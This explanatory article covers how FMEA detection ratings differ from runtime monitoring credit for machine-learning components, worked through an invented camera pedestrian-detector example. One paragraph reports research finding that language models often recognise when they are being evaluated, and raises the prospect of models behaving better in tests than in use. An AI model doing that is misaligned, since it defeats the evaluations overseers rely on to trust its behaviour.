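# Design-Time Detection and Runtime Diagnostic Coverage for Machine-Learning Failures

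## Faults, wrong predictions and the example used throughout

Safety engineers use "detection" for two activities. Before a product is released, they test it and study its design to find how it can fail. Once customers are using it, built-in diagnostics check it as it runs and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. Both activities matter for machine-learning components such as neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Each activity has its own measure, and teams sometimes record the result of one as the result of the other.

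Suppose a team builds a camera system that recognises pedestrians. The team keeps a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a worksheet with a row for each way the system can fail, and gives the row "pedestrian not reported" a detection rating of 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Later it adds a runtime monitor, which checks the network during driving and can raise an alarm, and lowers the rating to 3. This is a mistake in a car maker's design FMEA, because the scale presented by the quality centre of the German car industry's association, VDA QMC (2018), rates only detection activities "performed prior to delivery of the design for production". The tests before delivery are as weak as they were, but the new rating makes the row look well tested to whoever plans the test budget. Credit for the monitor belongs in a supplement called FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response).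 VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) explains that this supplement deals with risks in the customer's actual operations and has its own monitoring rating.

Some published advice encourages the mix-up. *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices* (Ranjith, 2026) tells manufacturers to score detection on real-time monitoring, clinical feedback and fallback logic. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) separates testing before deployment from monitoring in the field, but its FMEA table has a single "detection signals" column that lists both calibration gaps, which an engineer measures on labelled data, and spikes in tool errors, which show up in operation. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) provides new criteria for all three FMEA ratings because the traditional criteria had proved ambiguous for machine-learning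 development.

Such use is sometimes correct, because FMEA scales differ between industries. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses a scale from radiation oncology, on which D is the probability that a failure goes undetected in the clinic's workflow. A physician who reviews the network's output reduces that probability, so a lower D is correct. It is a mistake to lower D for the same reason on a worksheet that defines D differently.

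### Fault, error, failure

A fault is an abnormal condition in a part that can make the part fail, for example a memory cell stuck at zero in the camera's processor. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one, as defined in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, which reproduces the vocabulary of the car industry's main safety standard. The stuck cell causes an error when the processor stores a bright pixel there and reads back a dark one. A failure is the loss of behaviour that the designers intended, for example when the system does not report a pedestrian who is in the road. The failure mode is the form the failure takes, in this case "pedestrian not reported" rather than "pedestrian reported where there is none".

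A fault does not always lead to an error, and an error does not always lead to a failure. If the bad cell holds a patch of sky, the system's output will probably stay the same. The labels also depend on which level of the system an engineer is examining. A failure of the camera system is an input fault for the braking system that depends on it.

Random hardware faults arise during use, for example when a solder joint cracks after years of vibration or cosmic radiation flips a bit. Nobody can predict when one will occur in a particular car, but over many cars they follow a probability distribution. Engineers can therefore state a failure rate for a chip and calculate what share of it the safety mechanisms detect or control (the diagnostic coverage). Systematic faults are present in every copy of the product from the day of release. If a programmer swaps height and width in a line of code,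 the same fault can end up in a million cars. It stays dormant until an input triggers it, and removing it requires a change to the design or the process behind it. All software faults are systematic, because code does not wear out. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers risks from both kinds of fault.

### A wrong output with nothing broken

ISO limits that standard to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems. Suppose the camera's memory is sound, the code matches its design and the network was trained as planned. A woman under a large umbrella steps off the kerb at dusk, and the network outputs "empty road". This is an error because the true value was "one pedestrian", but it is hard to identify an abnormal condition that caused it.

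A second standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", defines two terms that fit this case. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in the specification, or in the technology's capabilities, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under certain conditions. A triggering condition is the circumstance in the driving scene that sets off that behaviour. Here the insufficiency is the network's weak performance on people whose outline is partly hidden, which does no harm until the car meets a triggering condition, in this case the umbrella at dusk. ISO 21448 also applies the idea to development. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Introducing The ML FMEA* that developers must look for functional insufficiencies in the specification of the machine learning and in the measurement data for it. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*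 (2026) gives two broad examples from driving, an unseen object and a shift in the data. It treats both as rare inputs but still rates the risk as high, because a missed detection can end in a crash.

Wrong labels are a convincing example of a fault in the training set, since somebody can find and correct them. The description fits the umbrella case less well, because the team can add pictures of umbrellas but there will always be other odd street sights that the set lacks. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) comes close to treating the umbrella case as a training-set fault too. It counts defects in a network's topology, learning algorithm or training set as faults peculiar to machine learning. It argues that such faults can only raise the error rate, so the failure is the same as in most other software, an incorrect output for some input. But it also accepts that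 a training set is necessarily incomplete and that developers must expect the component to fail from time to time.

A deeper reason they give is that nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Partial rules exist. Their example is a height limit of 9 feet (2.7 m), which a program can use to reject taller objects that the network has mistaken for people. But such a rule can't catch a missed pedestrian, because it can only be applied to objects the network has reported.

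Wrong predictions therefore fit neither of the older categories well. As with a systematic fault, every car with the same network has the weakness from the day of release, and the same image will normally produce the same miss. But engineers mostly have to describe the weakness by a rate, as they do for random faults. This rate depends on where and when people drive and hardly at all on the age of the parts. It is also less certain than a hardware failure rate. Salay and colleagues note that an estimate from development carries only a statistical guarantee and may not match what the system encounters on the road. Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a course at Carnegie Mellon University, conclude that engineers should treat the model as an unreliable component and make the system safe despite its mistakes.

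### Silent failures

Many hardware failures produce signs that a simple check can detect. A dead camera sends no images, and a corrupted message has the wrong checksum. A missed pedestrian produces no such sign. A pedestrian detector outputs a list of boxes, one for each person in the image, so the correct output for an empty road is an empty list. When the detector misses the woman under the umbrella, it also outputs an empty list, on time and in a valid format. A silent failure is a wrong output that carries no error signal and looks like a normal one.

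The same miss is easy to find in a test, because someone has marked the pedestrian in the test image and a program compares the mark with the output. On the road nobody has marked anything, so this comparison is not possible after release.

A low prediction score may signal a mistake, but according to *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), the prediction probability of a complex network does not fully represent its uncertainty, so it cannot guarantee that a monitor will foresee a failure. Missed objects are even harder to catch this way, because detectors commonly discard candidate boxes that score below a threshold, leaving no box or score for the object in the final output.

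A monitor must get its information from somewhere else. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023) describes monitors that draw on earlier experience or context, monitors that look for inconsistencies over time or between sensors, and monitors that estimate uncertainty. It cites one system in which developers trained a second detector on the internal features of a traffic-sign detector to find the signs that the first had missed. All these methods infer failure from indirect evidence, and the inference can be wrong.

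Mercolli and colleagues quantify the contrast with hardware in their FMEA of a generic medical-imaging workflow. They give a faulty prediction caused by a hardware failure a detection rating (D) of 1, the best value, because the chance of missing it is minimal. If the cause is a model that lacks robustness, which might miss tumour lesions, for example, they set D at 10, which on their scale means a probability above 0.2 that the failure stays undetected. They warn that the values are generic and that such ratings are subjective, so the difference reflects expert judgement rather than measurement. A physician in their workflow can still catch the mistake by looking at the images, but emergency braking leaves no time for human review.

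### A row of the worksheet

An FMEA row describes one failure, from cause to harm. For the camera system, the failure mode is "pedestrian not reported", the effect is that the car does not brake and hits the person, and one possible cause is a training set with too few partly hidden pedestrians. The row then lists the measures that should prevent the cause and the tests that should find it, and ends with three ratings from 1 to 10, where 10 is always the worst. Severity (S) rates the effect; here it is 10, since a person may die. Occurrence (O) rates how likely the cause is, given the preventive measures. Detection (D) rates how well the planned tests would find the failure mode or its cause before release. Older worksheets multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number. Mercolli and colleagues calculate 3 × 8 × 10 = 240 for the non-robust model and 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 for the hardware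 failure, though they ask whether simply multiplying the ratings makes sense. According to VDA QMC's (2023) summary, the joint handbook of the American and German car industries has replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority".

The worksheet can include only what the team has thought of. VDA notes that, for software in general, risks from unspecified or undetected states fall outside the analysis. The gap is wider with a learned component because, although the team can easily write a row for "pedestrian not reported", the list of triggering conditions for that failure is open-ended.

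### The running example

The example is a car whose automatic emergency braking relies on a camera. All numbers in the example are invented.

The car travels through a town at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). Its camera delivers 10 images a second, so the car moves 1.39 m between images. A neural network checks each image for pedestrians. When it reports one in the car's path, the braking function applies the brakes. The braking force takes 0.3 s to build up, and the car then slows at 8 m/s². The failure mode "pedestrian not reported" occurs when a person is in the car's path and within the camera's view, but the network's output does not include that person.

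A stuck memory cell, a bug in the code or an umbrella at dusk can each cause this failure. The braking function may receive the same empty list in all three cases, but engineers have to do quite different work to prevent each one from happening again.

Missing the woman in a single image may not matter much, because another image follows a tenth of a second later. But successive images are very similar, so whatever hides her in one is likely to hide her in the next few. How long the misses can continue before braking comes too late depends on how far away she is when she steps into the road. Engineers express this limit as the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible accident if no safety mechanism acts.

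## Detection in an FMEA: catching a failure mode before release

The team in the example gave "pedestrian not reported" a detection rating (D) of 8. This rating applies to the tests the team plans to run before release, and it would be the same if the network were twice as good. The definition comes from a handbook that the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American industry body, and its German counterpart VDA published together in 2019. According to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*, GM, Ford, Stellantis, BMW and Volkswagen are among the companies that accept it.

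AIAG and VDA (2019) call the detection rating "ability to detect" and scale it from 10 (very low) to 1 (very high). A team uses it to rate its detection controls, the tests, simulations and reviews that could reveal a failure mode or its cause. Omnex's *System FMEA / DFMEA / DVP&R* (2019), a training course on the AIAG and VDA handbook, places the design FMEA before release to production and links these controls to the verification test plan.

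### Down the scale from 10 to 1

The rating depends on whether a test can reveal the failure, how much experience the team has with the test, and when the test is run. A draft of the scale in VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018) shows how these criteria combine. In the table, "technical release" means approval of the design, which comes before the start of production.

| D | Detection control in the 2018 draft | Invented example for the pedestrian detector |
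|---|---|---|
| 10 | No test, or a test that cannot reveal the failure | All test images show empty roads |
| 9 | A general test, not aimed at this failure or its cause | Average accuracy on mixed street images |
| 8 | A new procedure, uncertain or little used; after technical release | A first attempt at a test with umbrellas, run on the approved design |
| 7 | A modified procedure, uncertain or little used; after technical release | A daylight test adapted for dusk, run on the approved design |
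| 4 | A proven procedure, but a new pattern of use; before technical release | A track test with dummies, proven on a motorway system and now used for a town system |
| 3 | A proven procedure and the same pattern of use as the previous product; before technical release | The same track test for the next model of the town system |
| 2 | Simulation that closely matches real operation, plus physical tests with high confidence; before technical release | Simulated street scenes that agree with results from the track |
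| 1 | Causes that the team has validated previously | A cause that earlier work has already settled |

The draft was an extract and had no rows for 5 and 6.

Many tests of neural networks belong at a detection rating of 9 because they include the failure but aren't designed to reveal it. Suppose the test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of them partly hidden under umbrellas, and the network misses all 20. Those misses add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate, which nobody is likely to notice. A team that wants a better rating has to collect enough pictures of partly hidden people and report the result for them separately.

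The team also has to gain experience with the new test. One way is to train a second network without any pictures of umbrellas and check that the test detects the weakness. If this network passes, then passing the test is little evidence that a network can handle images with umbrellas.

Each row has its own D because the rating applies to a failure mode and its cause. The same network can have a D of 3 for people walking in daylight and a 9 for people under umbrellas. Quality Digest (2020) describes the handbook's process as qualitative, in contrast to older manuals that tied occurrence ratings to failure probabilities. D is not a probability, so a 3 doesn't mean that the tests will find 70 or 97 per cent of the failures.

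### The corrected row for D = 7

The final handbook differs from the draft, and its row for D = 7 has changed again since publication. In the first printing, the row described a proven test method used so late in development that a failed test could delay production. AIAG (2020) corrected the row in June 2020 to describe a new, unproven method used early enough to change the production tools before release. The errata sheet for the Japanese edition, Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020), shows the two versions side by side and makes the same correction to a second copy of the table later in the handbook.

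The correction reverses both parts of the criterion. A team that gave a late but proven test a 7 based on an uncorrected copy should redo the rating. The new wording also separates how proven a test is from when it is run. In the draft's published rows, the little-used procedures came after technical release and the proven ones before it. Under the corrected row, a team with an untried umbrella test gets some credit for running it early, though 7 is still a poor rating.

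A neural network has no production tools such as moulds or presses. The closest equivalent is the time needed to collect pictures, retrain the network and repeat the tests. If this takes ten weeks and the umbrella test runs four weeks before launch, a team that finds the weakness must either postpone the launch or sell the car with it. VDA describes the wider problem that companies still mostly analyse software risks with methods designed primarily for hardware.

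The detection rating (D) is the same whatever the test finds. If the umbrella test shows that the network misses half of the people under umbrellas, the test has worked well and the network needs to change. A successful change lowers the occurrence rating (O) because it makes the failure less likely. The errata sheet supports this use of test results. An earlier note allowed product validation to lower only occurrence ratings from 7 to 10, and the corrected note removes that limit.

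### Other meanings of "detection"

Engineers from other industries may have learned a different definition of detection. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) traces FMEA to an American military procedure of 1949 and lists several later standards, including the military MIL-STD-1629A and the international IEC 60812. The MIL-STD-1629A worksheet has a column called "failure detection method", where the analyst records how an operator would notice the failure in use, for example from a warning light. For the missed pedestrian, the entry would be "none". Someone who adds a runtime monitor to the car can properly list it there.

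An older rating scale may also have contributed to the confusion. The version in Johnson's *FMECA* rates the likelihood of detection "by Design Control", with 10 for a failure that no design control detects. A reader who sees this phrase out of context could easily take a design control to be any safeguard built into the design, including a monitor. The 2018 draft is less ambiguous because it limits the rating to activities before the design is delivered.

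Mercolli and colleagues use a radiation-oncology scale on which D is a probability, ranging from below 10⁻⁴ to above 0.2. The first round of their analysis ignores all existing quality checks. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause harm. In this tree, a faulty network output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to recognise the error, so Mercolli and colleagues would reduce D in the second round.

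They also suggest that a vendor's robustness work, if it covers the failures that matter in a particular clinic, could lower O and possibly D. A single D rating can thus reflect both work done before delivery and a check made on the day of treatment. This is consistent with the scale, which measures only the chance that the failure gets through. But a reader of the worksheet can't tell from a low D whether the model was tested well or a physician is catching its mistakes. If the clinic later drops the physician's review to save time, the rating is no longer valid, even though the model hasn't changed.

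Recent writing on AI systems uses "detection" loosely, and even a single entry can be ambiguous. Pan and colleagues list an error on sentinel cases as one of their "detection signals". Sentinel cases are inputs with known answers, which a team could run before release, every night afterwards, or both. Younus and colleagues write that FMEA helps to detect potential failures before they appear in the physical system. In this sense, engineers detect a failure by thinking of it and writing it down, before any test. A worksheet for a learned component should therefore state which detection scale it uses.

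### Why a runtime monitor should not lower D

Suppose the team's monitor catches 40 of every 100 pedestrians the network misses on the road. The network still misses a woman under an umbrella just as often, and the team doesn't learn about this weakness before launch, so it doesn't retrain the network. The monitor may save her life, and the monitoring rating (M) already accounts for that. If the team also lowers the detection rating (D), it counts the same 40 catches twice.

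Like the German and American handbook, SAE International's FMEA standard, J1739 (2021), keeps the two ratings apart. It adopted content from the handbook and has a supplement with separate ratings for frequency and monitoring.

Setting D too low can also excuse the team from improving or justifying its controls. In VDA QMC's draft rules for action priority, a row has high priority if severity is 9 or 10, occurrence is 4 or 5, and D is between 7 and 10. The team must then improve its controls or explain in writing why they are adequate. If it lowers D from 8 to 3 because of a runtime monitor, the row no longer meets this condition, and the team may overlook the weak tests.

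This mistake matters less for a new detector. In the draft, priority is high for every value of the detection rating D once severity is at least 9 and occurrence at least 6. The description of occurrence 10 includes operating conditions that "vary widely and cannot be reliably predicted", which fits town traffic well. The mistake is therefore most likely to cause harm later, when years of use have lowered the occurrence rating enough for D to affect the priority.

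The monitor is part of the design and makes the car safer, so an FMEA of the whole car should reflect that improvement in how often the car fails to brake or how serious the result is. VDA's overview of design FMEA and FMEA-MSR notes that detection and reaction in operation may reduce the severity of a failure's effect. But the monitor does not make the team's tests better at finding a network that misses pedestrians.

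When engineers test a runtime monitor, the results count in the monitor's own rows of the FMEA. One of these rows is "no alarm when the network misses a pedestrian", and another is "alarm on an empty road", which could make the car brake for no reason. To test for the missing alarm, the team could replay 500 recorded scenes in which the network is known to have missed a pedestrian. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm in 200 of them. If the scenes resemble real traffic and the team has experience with the method, this row should get a low detection rating (D), because the test has clearly shown that the monitor stays silent in 60 per cent of the cases. The monitor is still poor, and the low D means only that the team was well placed to find this out before release. It would be wrong to copy the number into the network's row.

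The monitor can improve D in the network's row only if the team runs it during test drives before release and has people label every image that triggers an alarm. The monitor is then a search tool within a test procedure, which the team can rate like any other. The procedure will miss the failures that the monitor misses, so people also need to label a sample of images without alarms.

### Cases near the boundary

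Some activities in customers' cars help engineers improve the design. The draft scale refers to delivery of the design, which can happen after a car is sold because the maker can replace its software. A practical way to decide whether an activity comes before delivery is to check which version of the network it tests and whether customers already depend on that version.

In shadow mode, a new network runs in cars on the road and receives their camera images, but its output has no effect on the brakes. This can count towards D for the new network even in customers' cars, because the team can still change the network before it takes over. How much it counts depends on how the team recognises a miss. A thousand cars that each drive for one hour a day produce 36 million images a day at 10 images a second, far more than people can label. The team might save only the scenes in which the driver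 braked hard while the new network reported an empty road. This would catch the woman under the umbrella if the driver saw her in time, but not people whom the driver also overlooked or did not need to brake for. Without a comparison of this kind, shadow mode only collects data and does not count towards D.

In a staged release, by contrast, the maker activates the new network for, say, 1 per cent of customers, watches the results for a month and then extends it to everyone else. That month of observation should not lower D, even though 99 per cent of customers do not have the network yet. The design is already in use in the first group, where the network controls the brakes and a pedestrian it misses can die. The results can still affect the occurrence rating, because VDA QMC's draft has a column for experience with the product and a month of use without misses is experience. However, a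 small fleet will encounter few rare situations in that time.

A self-test at start-up counts as monitoring. Each time the driver starts the car, the processor might check its memory, then run the network on a stored picture of a pedestrian and compare the output with the correct answer. This can reveal a damaged memory cell or a corrupted copy of the network, but not the weakness with umbrellas, because an intact network gives the same answer to the stored picture every time. The maker may also run the test in the factory before the car leaves, as a detection control in a process FMEA. This is the manufacturing version of the worksheet, and its draft scale covers activities "performed prior to shipment of the product". The same code can therefore count in both the process FMEA and FMEA-MSR, for catching bad copies at two different times, but it doesn't count in the design FMEA row for the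 umbrella.

When the maker sends a new network to cars it has already sold, that network needs its own detection rating (D). Omnex's course teaches teams to update the FMEA whenever they plan to modify a component or use it in a new environment. Pan and colleagues write that evidence from an earlier configuration may no longer be valid after a change, so the team has to retest whatever the change affects. The team can keep the old D only if the same tests suit the new network equally well and it reruns them before release. VDA also describes a change-based review method in which the team lists each change's possible failure modes, then decides whether the change may proceed to the next release step.

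A runtime monitor can also indirectly lower the detection rating (D) of a later software version. If the monitor in version 1 raises an alarm at a pedestrian under an umbrella, and the car sends the images back, the team can label them and add them to the tests for version 2. Because these tests run before version 2 reaches customers, they can justify a lower D for that version, while the rating for version 1 stays the same.

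A network that continues to learn in the car is the hardest case. If each change takes effect immediately, it is used untested, and any failures it introduces should be rated 10 on the draft scale. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every lasting change a system makes to itself as a new version that must qualify again. In the car, this would mean holding back the changed network until it has passed a fixed set of tests. The team could then give those tests a D rating, but the tests would have to run without an engineer to examine surprising results, and they could only check for failures that someone had anticipated before the car was sold.

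## What testing before release can find in a learned component

Tests will lead to a fix for the network's weakness with umbrellas only if four things happen before the car goes on sale. The test set has to contain people under umbrellas at dusk, the network has to miss one of them during the test, a person or program has to detect the miss, and the team has to repair the network. Learned components cause problems at all four steps.

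The test set may lack umbrellas because teams usually collect one large set of images and split it into a training part and a test part. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) point out in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that both parts then come from the same distribution, so a good test result may not carry over to conditions missing from the collection. If nobody took pictures in the rain, the network never learned about umbrellas and no test includes one.

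A mechanical engineer can learn a lot from one test, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that software allows no such inference, because its failures come from specific and non-obvious combinations of events. A network might pass a test set that includes umbrellas because it recognises a woman under a red one, yet miss her under a black one.

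A test can reveal a miss only if the image is labelled correctly. If the person who labelled the test images also overlooked the woman, the network's empty list counts as correct. Good labels take time, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) warns that judging the outputs often makes a test much slower than real operation. If the team records 30,000 three-second scenes at 10 images a second, it has 900,000 images to label, which takes 2,500 hours at ten seconds per image.

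### How many encounters it takes

The team can calculate how likely it is to get through the first three steps. An encounter is one occasion on which a pedestrian is in the car's path, however many images the camera takes. If 1 encounter in 5,000 involves an umbrella at dusk and the network misses half of these pedestrians, the failure mode has a frequency p of 1 in 10,000 encounters.

A single test encounter fails to expose the weakness with probability 1 − p. If the encounters are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the weakness stays hidden through n encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of exposing it at least once is therefore:

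1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Butler and Finelli derive the same expression for control software that runs many times a second, assuming p stays constant. When p is small, the expression is very close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures.

| Test encounters (n) | Chance of exposing the weakness, perfect labels | Same, if labelling mistakes hide half the misses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 26% | 14% |
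| 10,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 78% |

Even 30,000 encounters produce only three misses on average. The team still has to identify the umbrella as the common factor, and three pictures of people in the rain leave many other possible explanations, such as wet glass or dark coats.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the network misses no one in 3,000 test encounters. Its failure rate could still be above zero. A reasonable upper limit is the failure rate p at which this result would have only a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit after any large number n of tests without a failure is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

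The limit's 95 per cent confidence level describes the test method. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at least 95 of 100 such test campaigns would find a failure. The confidence level does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that this network's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

For a car, a limit of 1 in 1,000 is a weak result. If 100,000 cars each have one encounter a week, they could still miss 100 pedestrians a week. The limit is also ten times the frequency of the umbrella weakness, which has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in any of the 3,000 tests.

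### Tests that resemble each other, or don't resemble the road

Both formulas apply to independent tests. A three-second encounter gives 30 images, but images of the same woman are almost the same test repeated 30 times. If a team collects 3,000 images from 100 encounters and the network makes no mistake on them, n should be 100, which gives a limit of 3 in 100. Setting n to 3,000 would give a limit of 1 in 1,000, which is too low. Even separate encounters are partly dependent if they come from one street or one dry week.

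This effect shows up in road-test records. Pan and colleagues analysed how often self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what independent events would have produced, and the variance of Pony AI's was about three times. Once the analysis allowed for this extra variance, an apparent improvement of 2 per cent a month in Waymo's rate could no longer be distinguished from no change.

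A biased selection of tests can also hide a weakness. If the team records mostly in dry weather, umbrellas may be ten times rarer in its tests than on customers' roads. The weakness then appears in 1 test encounter in 100,000, and 30,000 encounters have only a 26 per cent chance of exposing it. The rule of three still gives a valid limit, but only for roads like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability always refers to a particular environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a figure from one environment to another. More driving in dry weather only makes the dry-weather estimate more precise.

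Some language models can often distinguish tests from real use, which can make the tests unrepresentative. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect; the human comparison group scored 0.92. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it, but if the model does behave better, a low failure rate in recognisable tests puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, however many tests are run.

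### Very low failure rates

The required number of tests grows in proportion to the reliability that a team wants to show, which makes testing impractical for the most demanding systems. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

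Repairing faults during the test does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending this trend to the rate required for the ten-hour mission, they estimate that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear.

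Littlewood and Strigini explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing and repair continue. Frequent faults tend to be found first, so after each repair the remaining ones are rarer and removing them brings less benefit. In their data from a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation. A network that operates on streets, where conditions vary widely, probably has many weaknesses that are too rare to find by waiting for failures.

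They also calculate that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone with no prior opinion of it should expect an even chance of failure within the next 1,000. Someone who concludes after such a short test that the program will probably last a million hours must have more or less believed this beforehand.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles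 without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no worse.

Fleets can now drive distances on this scale. Waymo (2026), a driverless taxi company, reports having driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and now adding over 4 million a week. At that rate, it would take about 16 months to drive 275 million miles. The company also reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers have in the same areas.

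But these cars were already in service, so their miles cannot count as detection before release. The miles also do not settle the question about deaths, because Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury. None of Waymo's cities has significant snow, and analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, objects to Kalra and Paddock's starting point. The writer argues that it is unrealistic to ignore everything about a car except its miles without an accident, since nobody would develop one without many precautions. These precautions justify some confidence before the first mile, and safe driving adds to it. The objection is fair, but it helps less than one might hope, because the writer accepts that strong claims remain hard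 to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence beforehand.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests. They reject other engineers' reading of the early papers as setting a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The pedestrian detector may not need the reliability of a flight control system, because the driver is also supposed to brake. Its team should therefore first decide what miss rate is acceptable, then calculate how many independent encounters are needed to support it. If it takes 3 million encounters and the budget covers 30,000, the team knows before testing that driving alone won't be enough.

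### Looking for failures on purpose

Random driving mostly tests easy scenes. The network misses half of the people under umbrellas, so ten independent umbrella scenes have a 99.9 per cent chance of exposing the weakness, whereas random driving needed 30,000 encounters for a 95 per cent chance.

Pan and colleagues therefore recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates on the conditions where failures are most likely or most severe. A team can run the component more often than customers would, corrupt or distort its inputs, or test it in harsher conditions, such as bad weather. For example, a program can distort an image in small steps, each chosen to lower the network's score for the pedestrian, until the network misses her. This finds failures quickly, but it produces some images that no camera would ever take.

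A directed search still depends on someone's idea of what might go wrong. The team can reduce this dependence by varying many conditions at once. Six conditions, such as light, rain, clothing, distance, background and what the person is carrying, with five possible values each, give 15,625 combinations, but 25 well-chosen scenes are enough to include every pair of values, such as an umbrella at dusk. If the network fails only for an umbrella at dusk against a dark wall, the 25 scenes have at most a one-in-five chance of including that combination. If nobody listed "carrying an umbrella" among the values, the search can't find the failure.

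Directed tests also don't give a failure rate for the road. If the network misses 40 of 100 people in umbrella scenes, the team still needs to know how common such scenes are. If they make up 1 in 5,000 encounters, the weakness causes about 8 misses per 100,000 encounters. The 1 in 5,000 has to come from traffic observations, which may be much less certain than the test results.

Simulation makes large numbers of tests practical. At normal speed, one computer can play through 30,000 three-second encounters in 25 hours. Nobody has to label the images by hand, because the program that draws the street also places the pedestrian. But Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that once fast computers allow very extensive testing, confidence depends more on whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the method for judging the results. A simulator might draw umbrellas as clean, evenly lit shapes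 that the network handles easily. The team can check this by building some of the scenes on a test track and comparing the network's misses there with its misses in simulation, but for the rarest scenes it will have few real examples to compare.

### Proof instead of examples

Formal verification attempts to prove that a component has a property for every input in a defined set. For the pedestrian detector, the set could contain all versions of one photograph in which each pixel is up to two brightness levels lighter or darker. A grey image with a million pixels has 5 to the power of 1,000,000 such versions, so testing them one by one is impossible. A verification program can instead calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each part of the network could produce. If the lowest possible score for the pedestrian stays above the detection threshold, none of the versions can cause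 a miss. The calculated ranges tend to widen with each layer, and if they become too wide, the program reaches no conclusion.

In 2021 Rahman and colleagues wrote that most design-time methods of this kind did not scale to the large networks typical of robot vision. Faster tools can handle larger networks, but speed alone won't solve the problem of the umbrella. It changes far more than the brightness of a few pixels, and nobody has a formula for "all images of a person under an umbrella". A proof about small changes to one photograph is valid for that photograph and its close variants, but not for the many other images a camera could capture on a street.

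More generally, Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. If the description leaves out raindrops on the lens, the proof doesn't cover them. In 2011 they also complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

Verification is more useful for narrow requirements that engineers can write down completely. For example, the team could prove that the code around the network never forwards a box with a negative width, or that every report of a pedestrian reaches the braking function. These proofs would rule out some possible causes of "pedestrian not reported" and leave more of the test budget for the umbrella case.

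### A repair can cause new failures

When a programmer corrects a line that swapped height and width, colleagues can read the change and check which other parts of the program use it, but the correction may still be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that running the software for a long time without seeing a failure from it seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

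Retraining is a much less precise kind of repair. When the team adds pictures of umbrellas and trains again, every connection in the network can change, including those that helped it to recognise children or cyclists. Salay and colleagues note that training may produce a different result even on the same training set. Two networks that behave alike can still differ greatly inside, so it is hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

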